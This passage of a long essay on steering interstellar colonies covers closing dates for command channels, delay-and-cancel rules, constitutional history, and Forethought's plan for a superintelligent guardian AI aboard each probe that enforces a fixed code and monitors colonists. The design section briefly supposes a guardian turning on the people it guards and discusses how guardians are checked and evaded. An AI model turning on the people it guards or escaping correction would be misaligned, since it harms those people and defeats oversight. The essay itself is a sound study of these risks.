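A colony can enforce the closing date without trusting a message's timestamp, which a usurper could forge. If the channel closes 344 years after launch, a colony 10 light-years away stops accepting orders in year 354, and one 1,000 light-years away stops in year 1,344. Nothing that happens at home after year 344 can affect either colony before its cutoff, even if a usurper sends the keys ahead in a fast ship. A seed still flying at a tenth of light speed has to stop accepting orders in year 382, when it is 38 light-years out, so it can use the channel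 only if its receiver works in flight. Colonies also have to pass the closing date on to every seed they launch.

The builders have to lock the closing date, since one of a usurper's first orders would be to extend it. Requiring regular reauthorization instead, as MacAskill recommends for new institutions, would not help, because a usurper who held the keys would renew the channel.

### What the model leaves out

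The model's result depends heavily on its assumption that every capture is permanent. Suppose instead that usurpers hold home for ten years on average, and that the colonies still accept the lawful government's keys afterwards. With one capture every 10,000 years, usurpers would control home only 0.1% of the time, and the channel could stay open forever with little loss. Each usurper might still do some permanent damage. Home would be captured about ten times in 100,000 years, and if each capture ruined 1% of what the colonies could have been, the total loss would be nearly 10%. Even so, preventing usurpers from changing the key list does more good than halving the chance of a capture.

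The chance of capture may also fall with time. If it starts at one in 1,000 a year and halves every century, leaving the channel open permanently is better than a lock, because it prevents a 30% loss and causes a 13% loss. Closing the channel at the best time, after about 400 years, is barely better than never closing it.

Drift is another reason to keep the channel open longer. A colony that drifts can get its old values back from home only if its channel is open. If drift and capture would cause equal losses and home can repair drift quickly, the channel is worth keeping for as long as the yearly chance of drift is higher than the yearly chance of capture. This applies only to colonies whose change rule has survived.

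Other omissions favour closing the channel early. Real founders would be wrong about many things to different degrees, and home would probably notice the worst errors first, so later corrections would be worth less. Home can also send a disastrous "correction" in good faith. If this happens once every 1,000 years on average and the damage is permanent, the best closing date falls from 344 years to 113.

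*k* is a guess, and it may be lower for some kinds of error than for others. Forethought expects scientists to learn nearly everything about physical dangers, such as ways of destroying the universe, before any seed leaves, so it doubts colonies will need updates about them. That leaves mainly moral errors, and nobody knows how fast a civilization finds those.

The speed of light may also end the chance to correct a seed before the founders would choose to. With *k* at 1% a year and a star 10 light-years away, home has a 59% chance of finding an error in time to correct the seed before it lands if the seed travels at 10% of light speed, but only a 1.1% chance at 90%. If the worst thing the colony could do would happen on arrival, such as mining through the only microbes in the system, home should close the channel as soon as a new message could no longer reach the seed before it lands. Later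 messages could not prevent the harm and would still carry the risk. This deadline matters much less if the harm comes from how the colony uses its star over billions of years.

### Slow to start and quick to stop

The builders can make capture less dangerous by having colonies wait before they carry out an order. Suppose home sends an order in year *s* to a colony *D* light-years away, and the colony waits *W* years before acting. The order arrives in year *s* + *D* and takes effect in year *s* + *D* + *W*. If home sends a cancellation *x* years after sending the order, it arrives in year *s* + *D* + *x*, which is early enough if *x* is less than *W*, whatever the distance. With a 50-year wait, a government that retook home 49 years after a coup could cancel everything the usurpers had sent in the meantime, at every colony. A two-day wait would have been enough to cancel the orders of the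 faction that held the transmitter for one day in March 2240.

A seed in flight has to multiply the waiting period in this rule by the factor its speed adds to the time between signals from home. At 90% of light speed that factor is 4.4, so a cancellation sent 20 years after an order arrives 87 years after it by the seed's clock. A seed crossing to another galaxy that waited only 50 years by its own clock would already have obeyed the order.

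Colonies also have to keep accepting cancellations for 50 years after the channel closes to new orders. Otherwise a usurper could send orders in the final year, and nobody could cancel them.

It makes sense to require fewer keys to cancel an order than to send one. If sending takes three keys out of five and cancelling takes only one, a faction that wants to force an order through has to find and silence all the other keyholders, including any who live at another star. The drawback is that a faction with a single key can block every correction, and can cancel good ones from the previous 50 years that haven't yet taken effect. The colony then behaves like a locked one until home recovers. For the founders in the example, this would bring back the 30% chance of a serious error, which is much better than obeying a usurper.

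Waiting periods also make warnings safer. A usurper could misuse an alarm that told colonies to ignore home's keys permanently. Loyal staff could instead send a milder warning that doubles the waiting period for any order that hasn't yet taken effect. A usurper who sent his own values and then the warning would only delay his own order, and a false alarm would delay a legitimate order by 50 years.

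How much this helps depends on how long usurpers last. If a bad government survives 20 years on average, with the same chance of falling each year, about 8% of them would outlast a 50-year wait. The yearly chance of a successful capture would fall from one in 10,000 to about one in 120,000, and the best closing date would move from 344 years to about 590. But the wait would not stop the usurper the founders should fear most, a ruler who never dies and can foresee every rebellion.

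The wait also shortens the correction window. For a seed flying to a star 10 light-years away at a tenth of light speed, a 50-year wait cuts the window from 90 years to 40. At half of light speed, the window is only 10 years even without a wait, so with a 50-year wait no order could take effect before the landing.

Colonies could obey bans at once and delay only permissions. A stricter version accepts only bans. This reduces both the harm from capture and the benefit of correction, because a usurper can paralyse such a colony but can't easily use it for other ends, while home can't repair an error that calls for a new goal. Suppose bans can fix half of the founders' errors, and paralysis is a fifth as bad as an error. The open channel is then worth having if the chance of capture is below 37.5%, compared with 15% without the restriction.

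The builders could stop mistaken bans from piling up by making each one lapse after 50 years unless home renews it. A usurper's bans would then lapse after he fell, and home could ban something on weak evidence while it investigated. Some bans would still do damage immediately, so the builders would have to exempt a few activities, such as self-defence, from any ban sent by message.

### Evidence from constitutions

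Countries have tested rules for changing rules since the 18th century, and some of their constitutions require a wait. Under Norway's constitution, which dates from 1814, politicians must propose an amendment shortly after a general election, and parliament can vote on it only after the next one, so voters can first remove the people who proposed it. *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (The Local, 2014) reports that only 14 of some 900 national constitutions have lasted even a century, and that the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg and the political scientist James Melton think Norway's survived because it is easy to change.

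The evidence for that view comes from a much larger comparison, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007), which counted 792 constitutions in independent states since 1789 and recorded when each one ended. The average lifespan was 17 years. Half are likely to end by the age of 18, and only 19% reach 50. These figures imply that a constitution has a nearly 4% chance of ending each year, almost 400 times the chance of capture in the closing-date example.

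A constitution can end without a capture. Americans replaced their first one, the Articles of Confederation, because it left the national government too weak to raise taxes. But in the example, the channel is worth opening only if the chance of capture stays below 0.3% a year. A home as unstable as the average country would meet that limit only if fewer than about one in 13 constitutional endings gave the wrong people control of the keys. The danger also doesn't seem to fade quickly. The risk of a constitution ending was highest when it was around 10 and 35 years old and stayed fairly high until almost 50, and constitutions written since the First World War have had shorter lives than earlier ones.

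Elkins and colleagues estimated that an easily amended constitution has a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that is hard to amend. They attribute the difference to leaders' ambitions. In 1937 Getúlio Vargas declared Brazil's three-year-old constitution void because it would have stopped him from being re-elected the next year. Decades later, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia gained the right to run for re-election by amendment, so their constitutions survived. Bolivia's 1828 constitution prohibited amendment until 1838, and Bolivians had replaced it by 1831.

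This is good evidence for founders who want a system of government to last, but much weaker evidence for those who care about particular rules. The Latin American constitutions survived by giving up a limit that their drafters had written to restrain presidents. A founder who cared most about that limit would call the amendment a capture.

The written rule may also matter less than these figures suggest. Two of the three scholars later reported, in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), that a country's habit of amending predicts constitutional change better than its formal procedure does. If so, people's attitude at home to changing the colonies' values would matter more than the number of signatures an order needs. In a colony built without such habits, only the rule would govern change.

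The comparison with constitutions fails most clearly on enforcement. As Elkins and colleagues point out, a constitution can't enforce itself. It restrains a ruler only when enough people agree that he has broken it and expect others to resist with them. A rigid constitution ends when people stop obeying it, which sometimes frees them from a bad one. A colony whose machines follow their rules exactly could not escape bad rules this way. Its locked values, including any errors in them, might outlast every rigid constitution in history. The statistics on constitutions are a better guide to the home government, which would still depend on people's willingness to obey, but they cover barely two centuries and include few constitutions that lasted even 50 years.

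Germany has tried locking only part of its constitution. In March 1933 the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws by itself, even ones that departed from the constitution. The Act received the two-thirds majority required for an amendment, after the police had arrested the Communist deputies and while stormtroopers stood in the hall. A colony that checked only the vote would have accepted such a change. The Act was due to lapse in 1937, but by then every deputy owed his seat to the Nazis, and they renewed it.

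West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, lets two-thirds of each chamber of parliament change most of it. But Article 79(3) rules out any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' part in making laws, or the principles of Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. The article doesn't list itself among the things it protects. Most German lawyers think parliament still couldn't delete it, but a seed's software would need an explicit rule against that. Article 146 also lets the German people adopt an entirely new constitution, so the public can get around the limits on parliament. A colony's founders would have to decide whether anyone should have that power. Germany's lock has held for 77 years, but no government has tried to abolish what it protects, so nobody knows how strong it is.

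Thomas Jefferson thought that no generation had the right to make such a lock. In a September 1789 letter to James Madison, he used French mortality tables to calculate that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and eight months. He concluded that a majority could bind the country for about 19 years, after which its laws should lapse. He expected the objection that people who can repeal a law are just as free as people whose laws expire. He answered that factions take over the public councils, bribery corrupts them, and many other obstacles hinder repeal, so a law that expires by itself is easier to manage.

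Madison replied in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He feared that a government renewed so often would lose the respect that comes with age, that each renewal would create new factions, and that the country might one day have no government at all. He preferred to treat people's silence as consent.

A colony also needs a rule for when home goes silent. Madison's rule suits the founding values, and Jefferson's suits the orders home sends later. If the founding values lapsed whenever home failed to renew them, a colony whose home had died would be left with an enormous industry and no prohibitions, the worst form of Madison's interregnum. Later orders can safely lapse because the colony then returns to its founding values. This also makes a usurper's orders end soon after his rule does, though the colony may already have done something irreversible.

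Madison also argued that the dead have a claim on the living who benefit from their improvements. This claim is stronger in a colony than in a country. Jefferson began from the idea that the earth belongs to the living, but colonists would owe their air, their machines and perhaps their own minds to the seed's founders. Madison limited the claim, though, to what the dead had advanced to the living. On that principle the founders might reserve part of a star system for their own purposes, but could hardly claim the right to direct all of it for ever.

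Jefferson's figure of 19 years depends on how quickly people die. In a colony of minds that never died, the majority that agreed to a rule could still be alive a million years later, and his argument would let them bind themselves for all that time. But if new minds doubled the colony's population in 50 years, those who had agreed to the rule would by then be a minority, even if none had died.

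## A fixed core enforced on every probe

Germany's constitution locks a few principles and lets parliament change the rest. The builders of a seed could likewise give every colony a fixed core of a few rules that no message can change, and leave everything else open. A remote colony has no court above it to enforce those rules, so the most developed design of this kind, the nightwatchman proposal that Forethought published in August 2026, puts an enforcer on board each probe.

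The idea comes from *AI 2040*, a plan by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the plan in July. A supplement to the plan on how people might share out the stars suggests in passing that every probe sent to another star could carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to stop the colony from seizing what belongs to others. The name alludes to the philosopher Robert Nozick's nightwatchman state, whose only functions are to protect people from force and theft and to enforce contracts. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a similar guardian for Earth and mentions that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple were thinking about one in 2022.

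### What the guardian does

Under Forethought's plan, every probe that leaves the solar system carries a guardian, a superintelligent AI that enforces a code forbidding colonists to violate other people's property rights, destroy the universe, or create suffering on an astronomical scale. To do this, the guardian has to stay stronger than everyone else in the star system combined. It therefore monitors industrial growth and allows new superintelligent AIs only if they share its goals or can't interfere with it. It lets no probe leave without a copy of itself on board, and it blocks launches that break the rules against wasteful racing. Otherwise, the colonists govern themselves.

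Suppose a colony lands in 2300. In 2350 the colonists abolish money, and the guardian does nothing. In 2360 they build 20 seeds with no guardians aboard, and the guardian blocks the launch until each seed has one. In 2400 they start work on a computer that would run a billion minds in agony for entertainment, and the guardian shuts the project down.

Forethought adds some optional duties. Guardians could enforce contracts between star systems, which would help parties who can't check on each other, and could perhaps collect taxes for scientific research or defence against aliens. They could also switch themselves off one day.

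The core is fixed only for the colonists. The guardian is correctable because it accepts new policies from "legitimate authorities", for example when everyone votes to add a prohibition. The builders would still have to lock its supremacy, its duty to put a copy on every outgoing probe, and its rule for deciding which authorities are legitimate.

### Why the enforcer has to be on the spot

Police on Earth mostly act after a crime, but that would be hard to do between stars. If a colony started tormenting a billion minds and the nearest neighbour willing to intervene were 100 light-years away, the neighbour would find out after 100 years, and a fleet travelling at half of light speed would need another 200 to get there. If star systems are easy to defend, the fleet would lose. Forethought doubts it would even set out, since the neighbours would probably prefer to mind their own business and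 strengthen their own defences.

Some crimes could destroy everyone able to punish them. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (Stone, 2025) lists disasters that might start at one star and ruin a whole galaxy. They include self-replicating weapons, hostile superintelligence, and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact. The most alarming is vacuum decay, which Forethought warns a reckless colony could set off. If empty space is not in its lowest energy state, a large enough bubble of a lower state would keep growing and destroy everything it reached.

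Settling many stars protects a civilization against asteroids, but each independent star system adds another place where someone could start one of these disasters, on purpose or by accident. Stone argued that, given enough systems and time, someone will. Stone thought the most likely motive was to end suffering on a galactic scale. If so, a guardian that prevents such suffering also removes the main reason for destroying the galaxy.

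Stone's remedy was a system of government that spreads with the settlers or ahead of them and that nobody could overthrow or avoid. It would know every route to such a disaster, see all relevant activity, have the power to stop it, and be able to deal with any aliens it met. Stone admitted that this comes close to describing God, and wanted to ban interstellar travel until somebody had solved the problem.

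### How likely one rogue colony is to doom the rest

Toby Ord replied that he had long wanted a common constitution for all settlements, but hadn't noticed that the risk of accidents grows with the number of colonies even when every colony means well. In his simple model, each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying its own civilization and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone's. Survivors can resettle ruined planets. With one planet, the whole civilization has a 10% chance of dying each century, and with two it has about a 1% chance. The risk is lowest with six planets, at about seven in a million, and rises to 63% with a million planets.

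Guardians would reduce the chance that a planet destroys everyone, but in Ord's model, cutting that chance from one in a million to one in 10¹⁵ raises the safest number of planets only from six to 15. Each planet beyond that number makes the whole less safe, so a civilization that settles a galaxy has to do it for the sake of the lives there.

All this assumes that physics allows such a disaster. In *Destroying the universe*, Damon Binder estimates a 25% chance that an advanced civilization could trigger vacuum decay on purpose. His estimate combines a 10% chance of triggering it through the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, with a 16% chance of triggering it through whatever theory unites gravity with quantum physics. Stone had put the chance that vacuum decay is possible at 50%, drawing on *Vacuum Decay*, a survey of physicists. Lukas Finnveden objected that the survey's figure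 was for whether vacuum decay could happen at all, and that the physicists thought it much less likely that technology could cause it.

This matters for Stone's claim of near-certainty. As the commenter Michael St Jules pointed out, not knowing what kind of world we live in is different from each colony carrying its own independent risk. If Binder is right, there is a 75% chance that no number of colonies could cause vacuum decay, so the risk from it can't exceed 25%. That is still an enormous risk, and Binder concludes that letting settlers do whatever they like would be unwise.

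Finnveden was also more confident that colonies could defend themselves against weapons. To hit something light-years away, an attacker has to concentrate a great deal of energy on a tiny spot, and the target can dodge by moving unpredictably. Stone had expected attackers to win in the end, but leans towards the defenders in *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), and puts the chance that any galaxy-ending danger is real at between 20% and 70%, depending on the day. There is still a case for a guardian even if defences are good, because they are useless against vacuum decay and would also protect a colony that tortures its inhabitants. Aviel Parrack, who had long opposed strong space government because it might become a tyranny, came to favour some form of it partly for this reason.

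Finnveden didn't think settlement would doom the future, because he expected people to solve the problem first. One solution he had in mind was to send AI monitors with the settlers, so he and Stone disagreed more about how dangerous settlement was than about how to make it safer.

Other proposals would make most colonies harmless. Ord suggested that some colonies could have no people, some could be comfortable but low-tech, and some could house people in virtual worlds from which they couldn't affect anything outside. Stone considered limiting how much matter and energy each colony may own and relying on neighbours to punish any that exceed the limit. A few colonies could defeat this by pooling their resources, and Stone expected this to happen often among billions of civilizations.

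Stone also sees a more hopeful possibility, that advanced civilizations will come to agree on morality, or at least on not risking everyone's lives. But if there are 10¹⁵ colonies and one in a trillion disagrees, a thousand colonies are still willing to take the risk.

### One failure in 10¹⁵

Forethought asks for 100% reliability, meaning that the expected number of failures, over all colonies and the whole future, should be far below one. It refers to billions of galaxies with millions of star systems each, or at least 10¹⁵ systems. The expected number of failures is the number of guardians multiplied by the chance that each one fails. With one guardian per system, each guardian's chance of ever failing has to be below 10⁻¹⁵ to keep the expected number below one, and below 10⁻¹⁷ to keep it below a hundredth. If guardians serve for 10 billion years, or 100 million centuries, the stricter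 limit is 10⁻²⁵ per century.

Nobody could establish this by testing. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 10⁻¹⁵, the builders would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ consecutive trials without a failure, three for every guardian they meant to launch. They would have to rely on mathematical proof and spare parts instead. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software (programs proven to meet their specification) will be enough. Backups and error correction can make random damage that rare, as the voting among stored copies showed, but they can't fix a mistake in the design or the specification.

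Ord made the target less daunting by distinguishing a design's actual chance of failure from the builders' confidence in it. If the builders are 99% sure that a design can't fail, and think it would fail often if they are wrong, they face a 1% chance of disaster however many copies they launch.

The demand for less than one failure also makes most sense for the ban on destroying the universe, because a single failure could destroy everything. If one guardian in a million fails to prevent suffering, a billion star systems could become places of torment, but they would be only a millionth of the total. Someone who compares total good with total harm might accept that, but Stone wrote in an exchange with Parrack that we should not tolerate a mostly great future in which some star systems collapse or suffer, even if the sum is positive.

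### One design or several

If all the guardians are identical, one bug could disable them all. Forethought suggests using several very different designs that enforce the same code, but notes that more designs mean a higher chance that one of them is flawed.

Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a flaw that lets colonists get around it, and that with so many colonies somebody will find any flaw. If every colony has the same design, there is a 1% chance that it fails everywhere. If ten independent designs are each used in a tenth of the colonies, the chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, and the chance that all ten are flawed is one in 10²⁰. In both cases, an average of 1% of colonies have a flawed design.

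For vacuum decay, a single shared design is better, because one unguarded group of colonies is as deadly as if every group were unguarded. The 9.6% is therefore nearly ten times as bad as the 1%.

Varied guardian designs are at least as good as a single design for limiting suffering. The harm stays where it starts, so the average loss is the same either way, but with ten designs the chance that more than half of all colonies are badly guarded is only about one in five billion. Variety also protects against a guardian that turns on the people it guards, a serious danger because it would be stronger than all of them. In *interstellar travel will probably doom the long term future*, a LessWrong discussion of Stone's argument, a commenter observed that backups elsewhere could restore whatever was lost in one place. That works only if some well-governed places remain, and it can't undo suffering.

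Land grabs fall between these cases. Colonists who escaped their guardian could launch unguarded seeds at every unclaimed star. If settled systems are easy to defend, colonies with sound guardians can keep the damage out, and different designs are tolerable. If they aren't, one bad design endangers everyone, and a shared design is better.

The builders can avoid much of this trade-off by putting several designs in each colony instead of giving different colonies different designs. The proposal for an Earth-bound guardian has a version of this, with an American and a Chinese watchman overseeing each other, or separate systems to choose an action, check that it is within the rules, and carry it out. With the same 1% chance of a flaw, the arrangements compare like this:

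| Arrangement | Chance that some colony can break the code | Chance that every colony can |
|---|---|---|
| One design everywhere | 1% | 1% |
| Ten designs, each guarding a tenth of the colonies | 9.6% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| Three designs in every colony, deciding by majority | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Three designs in every colony, any of which can stop a project | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

Letting any one of the three guardians stop a project has a drawback, because flaws can also make a guardian too strict. If each design has a 1% chance of mistaking harmless projects for threats, there is about a 3% chance that at least one of the three will obstruct every colony's harmless work for as long as it runs. It might be worth accepting that risk for projects that could destroy the universe and using majority votes for all others.

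As with the voting copies, the low chances of failure depend on the flaws being independent. If there is a 0.5% chance that all the teams make the same mistake, perhaps because they used the same AI to write their code, no arrangement can bring the chance of failure below 0.5%.

### Too hard or too easy to change

Forethought calls its proposal a lock-in event. If the code is broad and hard to update, it may block moral progress, and Forethought is glad that no past government could fix its laws forever. If the code is narrow, bad actors will find loopholes, and if it is easy to update, they will rewrite it.

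Easy updates are more dangerous here than in an ordinary correctable colony. A usurper who sends false orders to an ordinary colony succeeds only if its machines can overcome local resistance. Here, if he gets an order past the guardians' checks, he commands a force in every star system that is too strong for the people there to resist. Most updates would probably concern political and moral rules, which a usurper would want to change, rather than physical dangers.

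Deciding who may change the code is therefore most of the problem, and Forethought leaves it open, referring readers to the voting and market schemes discussed in the "Mitigating downside risks" section of the *AI 2040* supplement. A simple vote with one vote per mind would let a colony win every election by copying itself a trillion times, and one vote per star system would let the fastest settlers win. For colonies within 10,000 light-years of home, a single amendment would also need about 30,000 years, because the proposal, the returning votes and the result would each take up to 10,000 years to travel. Warnings about new dangers couldn't wait that long. They would also have to be encrypted so that only guardians could read them, because a message explaining how to destroy the universe would teach its readers how to do it.

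The proposal for an Earth-bound guardian would require a consensus of the major powers to amend the guardian's duties or retire it. Its author warns against naming the United States and China in the rule, because they may not matter in 100 years. Writing only "the major powers" avoids this problem but leaves the guardian to decide who they are.

Even a short code can favor some people over others. A rule as neutral-sounding as "respect property rights" makes the guardian protect the claims of whoever owned the stars when it launched. *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that under *AI 2040* the distribution of wealth before advanced AI would become permanent ownership of cosmic resources, with some people buying up other people's galaxies. Apart from this objection, its author thinks the plan's future would be far better than the one we should expect. On Earth, people who inherit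 an unjust division can vote to change it or, as a last resort, revolt, but a revolt against a guardian can't succeed.

The Earth-bound proposal illustrates the problem with an imaginary treaty from 1700, in which the other great powers give England the whole galaxy beyond the Earth in return for parts of Canada. Nobody would think that treaty binding now, because the powers of 1700 couldn't speak for later generations and had no idea what they were giving away. Under the proposal, the guardian would block early claims of this kind, including probes sent to enforce them. The two proposals could conflict here, because a guardian on a probe protects the property rights in its code, while a guardian on Earth would first have to ask whether anyone was entitled to claim the stars yet.

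The ban on suffering is also vague. According to the *AI 2040* supplement, even superintelligent AIs might need to think hard to decide exactly what to prohibit. If a colony let people fast for weeks or relive their ancestors' wars in full, a guardian would need some way to decide whether a billion volunteers doing that for a thousand years counts as astronomical suffering.

### After the last update

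The expansion of space will eventually cut off messages from home to guardians in distant galaxies, as Forethought acknowledges. Each guardian will then keep the code it has. So whoever controls the transmitter when the last message that can reach a galaxy leaves home decides the final code of the guardian there. After that, the guardian could take orders from local authorities, but its purpose is to restrain them.

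Forethought suggests that guardians could switch themselves off once people have settled every reachable star system and, ideally, the galaxies have drifted out of contact. Once they have, a disaster in one galaxy could no longer spread to the others. This would free the colonists from the code, whereas closing a channel on a fixed date would lock them to its last version. The loss of freedom would also be small, since most lives may come after the separation, when surveillance would be over.

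But the same fact counts against switching off the ban on suffering. If most lives come after the separation, a ban that ended then would cover only a small fraction of them, and Forethought concedes that a switch-off would not prevent suffering. The builders could end the other two bans and keep this one. Colonies would then have a permanent guardian, but it would be less intrusive in some respects because it would no longer have to control launches to other galaxies.

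A switch-off rule also needs a reliable trigger. The galaxies will take about 150 billion years to drift out of contact, and if dark energy fades, they may never do so. A guardian should therefore measure the expansion of the universe instead of counting years, but colonists who want to be rid of it would have a reason to tamper with its instruments.

### Guardians that arrive late

The scheme works only if every dangerous probe leaves with a guardian. Forethought allows exceptions for very slow probes and ones that can't copy themselves, since they threaten nobody. The rule has to be in force before anyone launches a probe fast enough to win a race to other stars, or advanced enough to lead to a galaxy-wide disaster, and nobody knows where those thresholds lie. A guardian sent later might never catch an earlier seed, or might find a colony strong enough to keep it out.

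The overtaking formula for seeds shows how little a guardian's launch can be delayed. An unguarded seed that leaves at half of light speed with a 100-year lead stays ahead of a guardian travelling at 99% of light speed for 101 light-years. If the seed travels at 95%, a ten-year lead keeps it ahead for 235 light-years, and there are about 200,000 stars within that distance. If both travel at 99%, the guardian never catches up.

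Stone worried less about missions in the next few decades. They would be slow, and their crews probably wouldn't hurry on to the next star, so a faster ship could catch up and invite them to join. But Stone admitted that the idea was unattractive and that the settlers might be able to refuse.

Even a guardian that travels with the seed may start late, because a light seed has to build its large computers after it lands. The guardian has to be the first large mind the colony starts, because a different mind started first could build its own industry and refuse to switch the guardian on.

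### What the guardian has to see

How much surveillance the guardian needs depends on the prohibition. Vacuum decay may need relatively little, because it seems very hard to trigger. Triggering it through the Higgs field would take less than a kilojoule, roughly enough to warm a cup of water by one degree, but Binder thinks nobody could reliably arrange the particles precisely enough. One suggested method would need a particle accelerator about 25 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Moon. Making tiny black holes, which some physicists think could also trigger the decay, seems to require engineering on the scale of a galaxy. A guardian could detect projects this large without monitoring private communications. If somebody found a small and easy method, the guardian would have to monitor every workshop.

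Forethought hopes that watching large industrial sites will be enough, though the guardian would also have to detect plans to disable it. Forethought also hopes that nobody will need Bostrom's "freedom tags", devices that everybody would wear so that a monitoring system could catch anyone building a dangerous weapon. It suggests different levels of vigilance for different threats, since a few people evading galactic taxes would do little harm, whereas the watch for vacuum decay has to be nearly perfect.

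Preventing suffering takes the closest inspection. A computer may look the same from outside whatever it is running, so the guardian would have to examine what the minds inside it feel. It would have to do this in every computer big enough to hold many minds, which would give it access to the most private thing colonists have.

Jacob Watts, replying to Stone, suggested a milder option, a narrow monitoring system that immediately deletes anything irrelevant and has little power of its own, but raises the alarm when it detects a real danger. Stone doubted that help could arrive before somebody had triggered vacuum decay. An alarm might be enough for suffering or a slow military build-up if people inside the system could act on it, but a colony in which everyone approved of the torture would ignore it.

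Some people would object to the guardian even if it never looked at them, because their colony could never be fully independent. Forethought answers that alternatives such as filling the universe with identical blissful computation, or having one very wise AI make every important decision, would leave even less freedom. It thinks its scheme may be close to the minimum lock-in needed to avoid catastrophe. That claim is weaker if nobody can destroy the universe, which Binder considers 75% likely, because the guardian would then only prevent harms that a civilization could survive.

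Forethought also says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the guardian will enforce only the narrow code. It wouldn't trust any present government with such power, because tools for catching terrorists also catch dissidents. But it expects people will eventually build AI systems with provable limits. The experiments on training AI values show that this is still far off.

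The guarantee would also have to hold as the colony's other minds become more intelligent. A guardian that never changes would have to keep every other mind less intelligent than itself forever. Under the Earth-bound proposal, the guardian could improve itself so that other AIs could safely improve too, but someone would then have to prove that each new version kept the old goals. The guardian might be the only mind in the colony able to check such a proof, outside a few of the colony's own laboratories.
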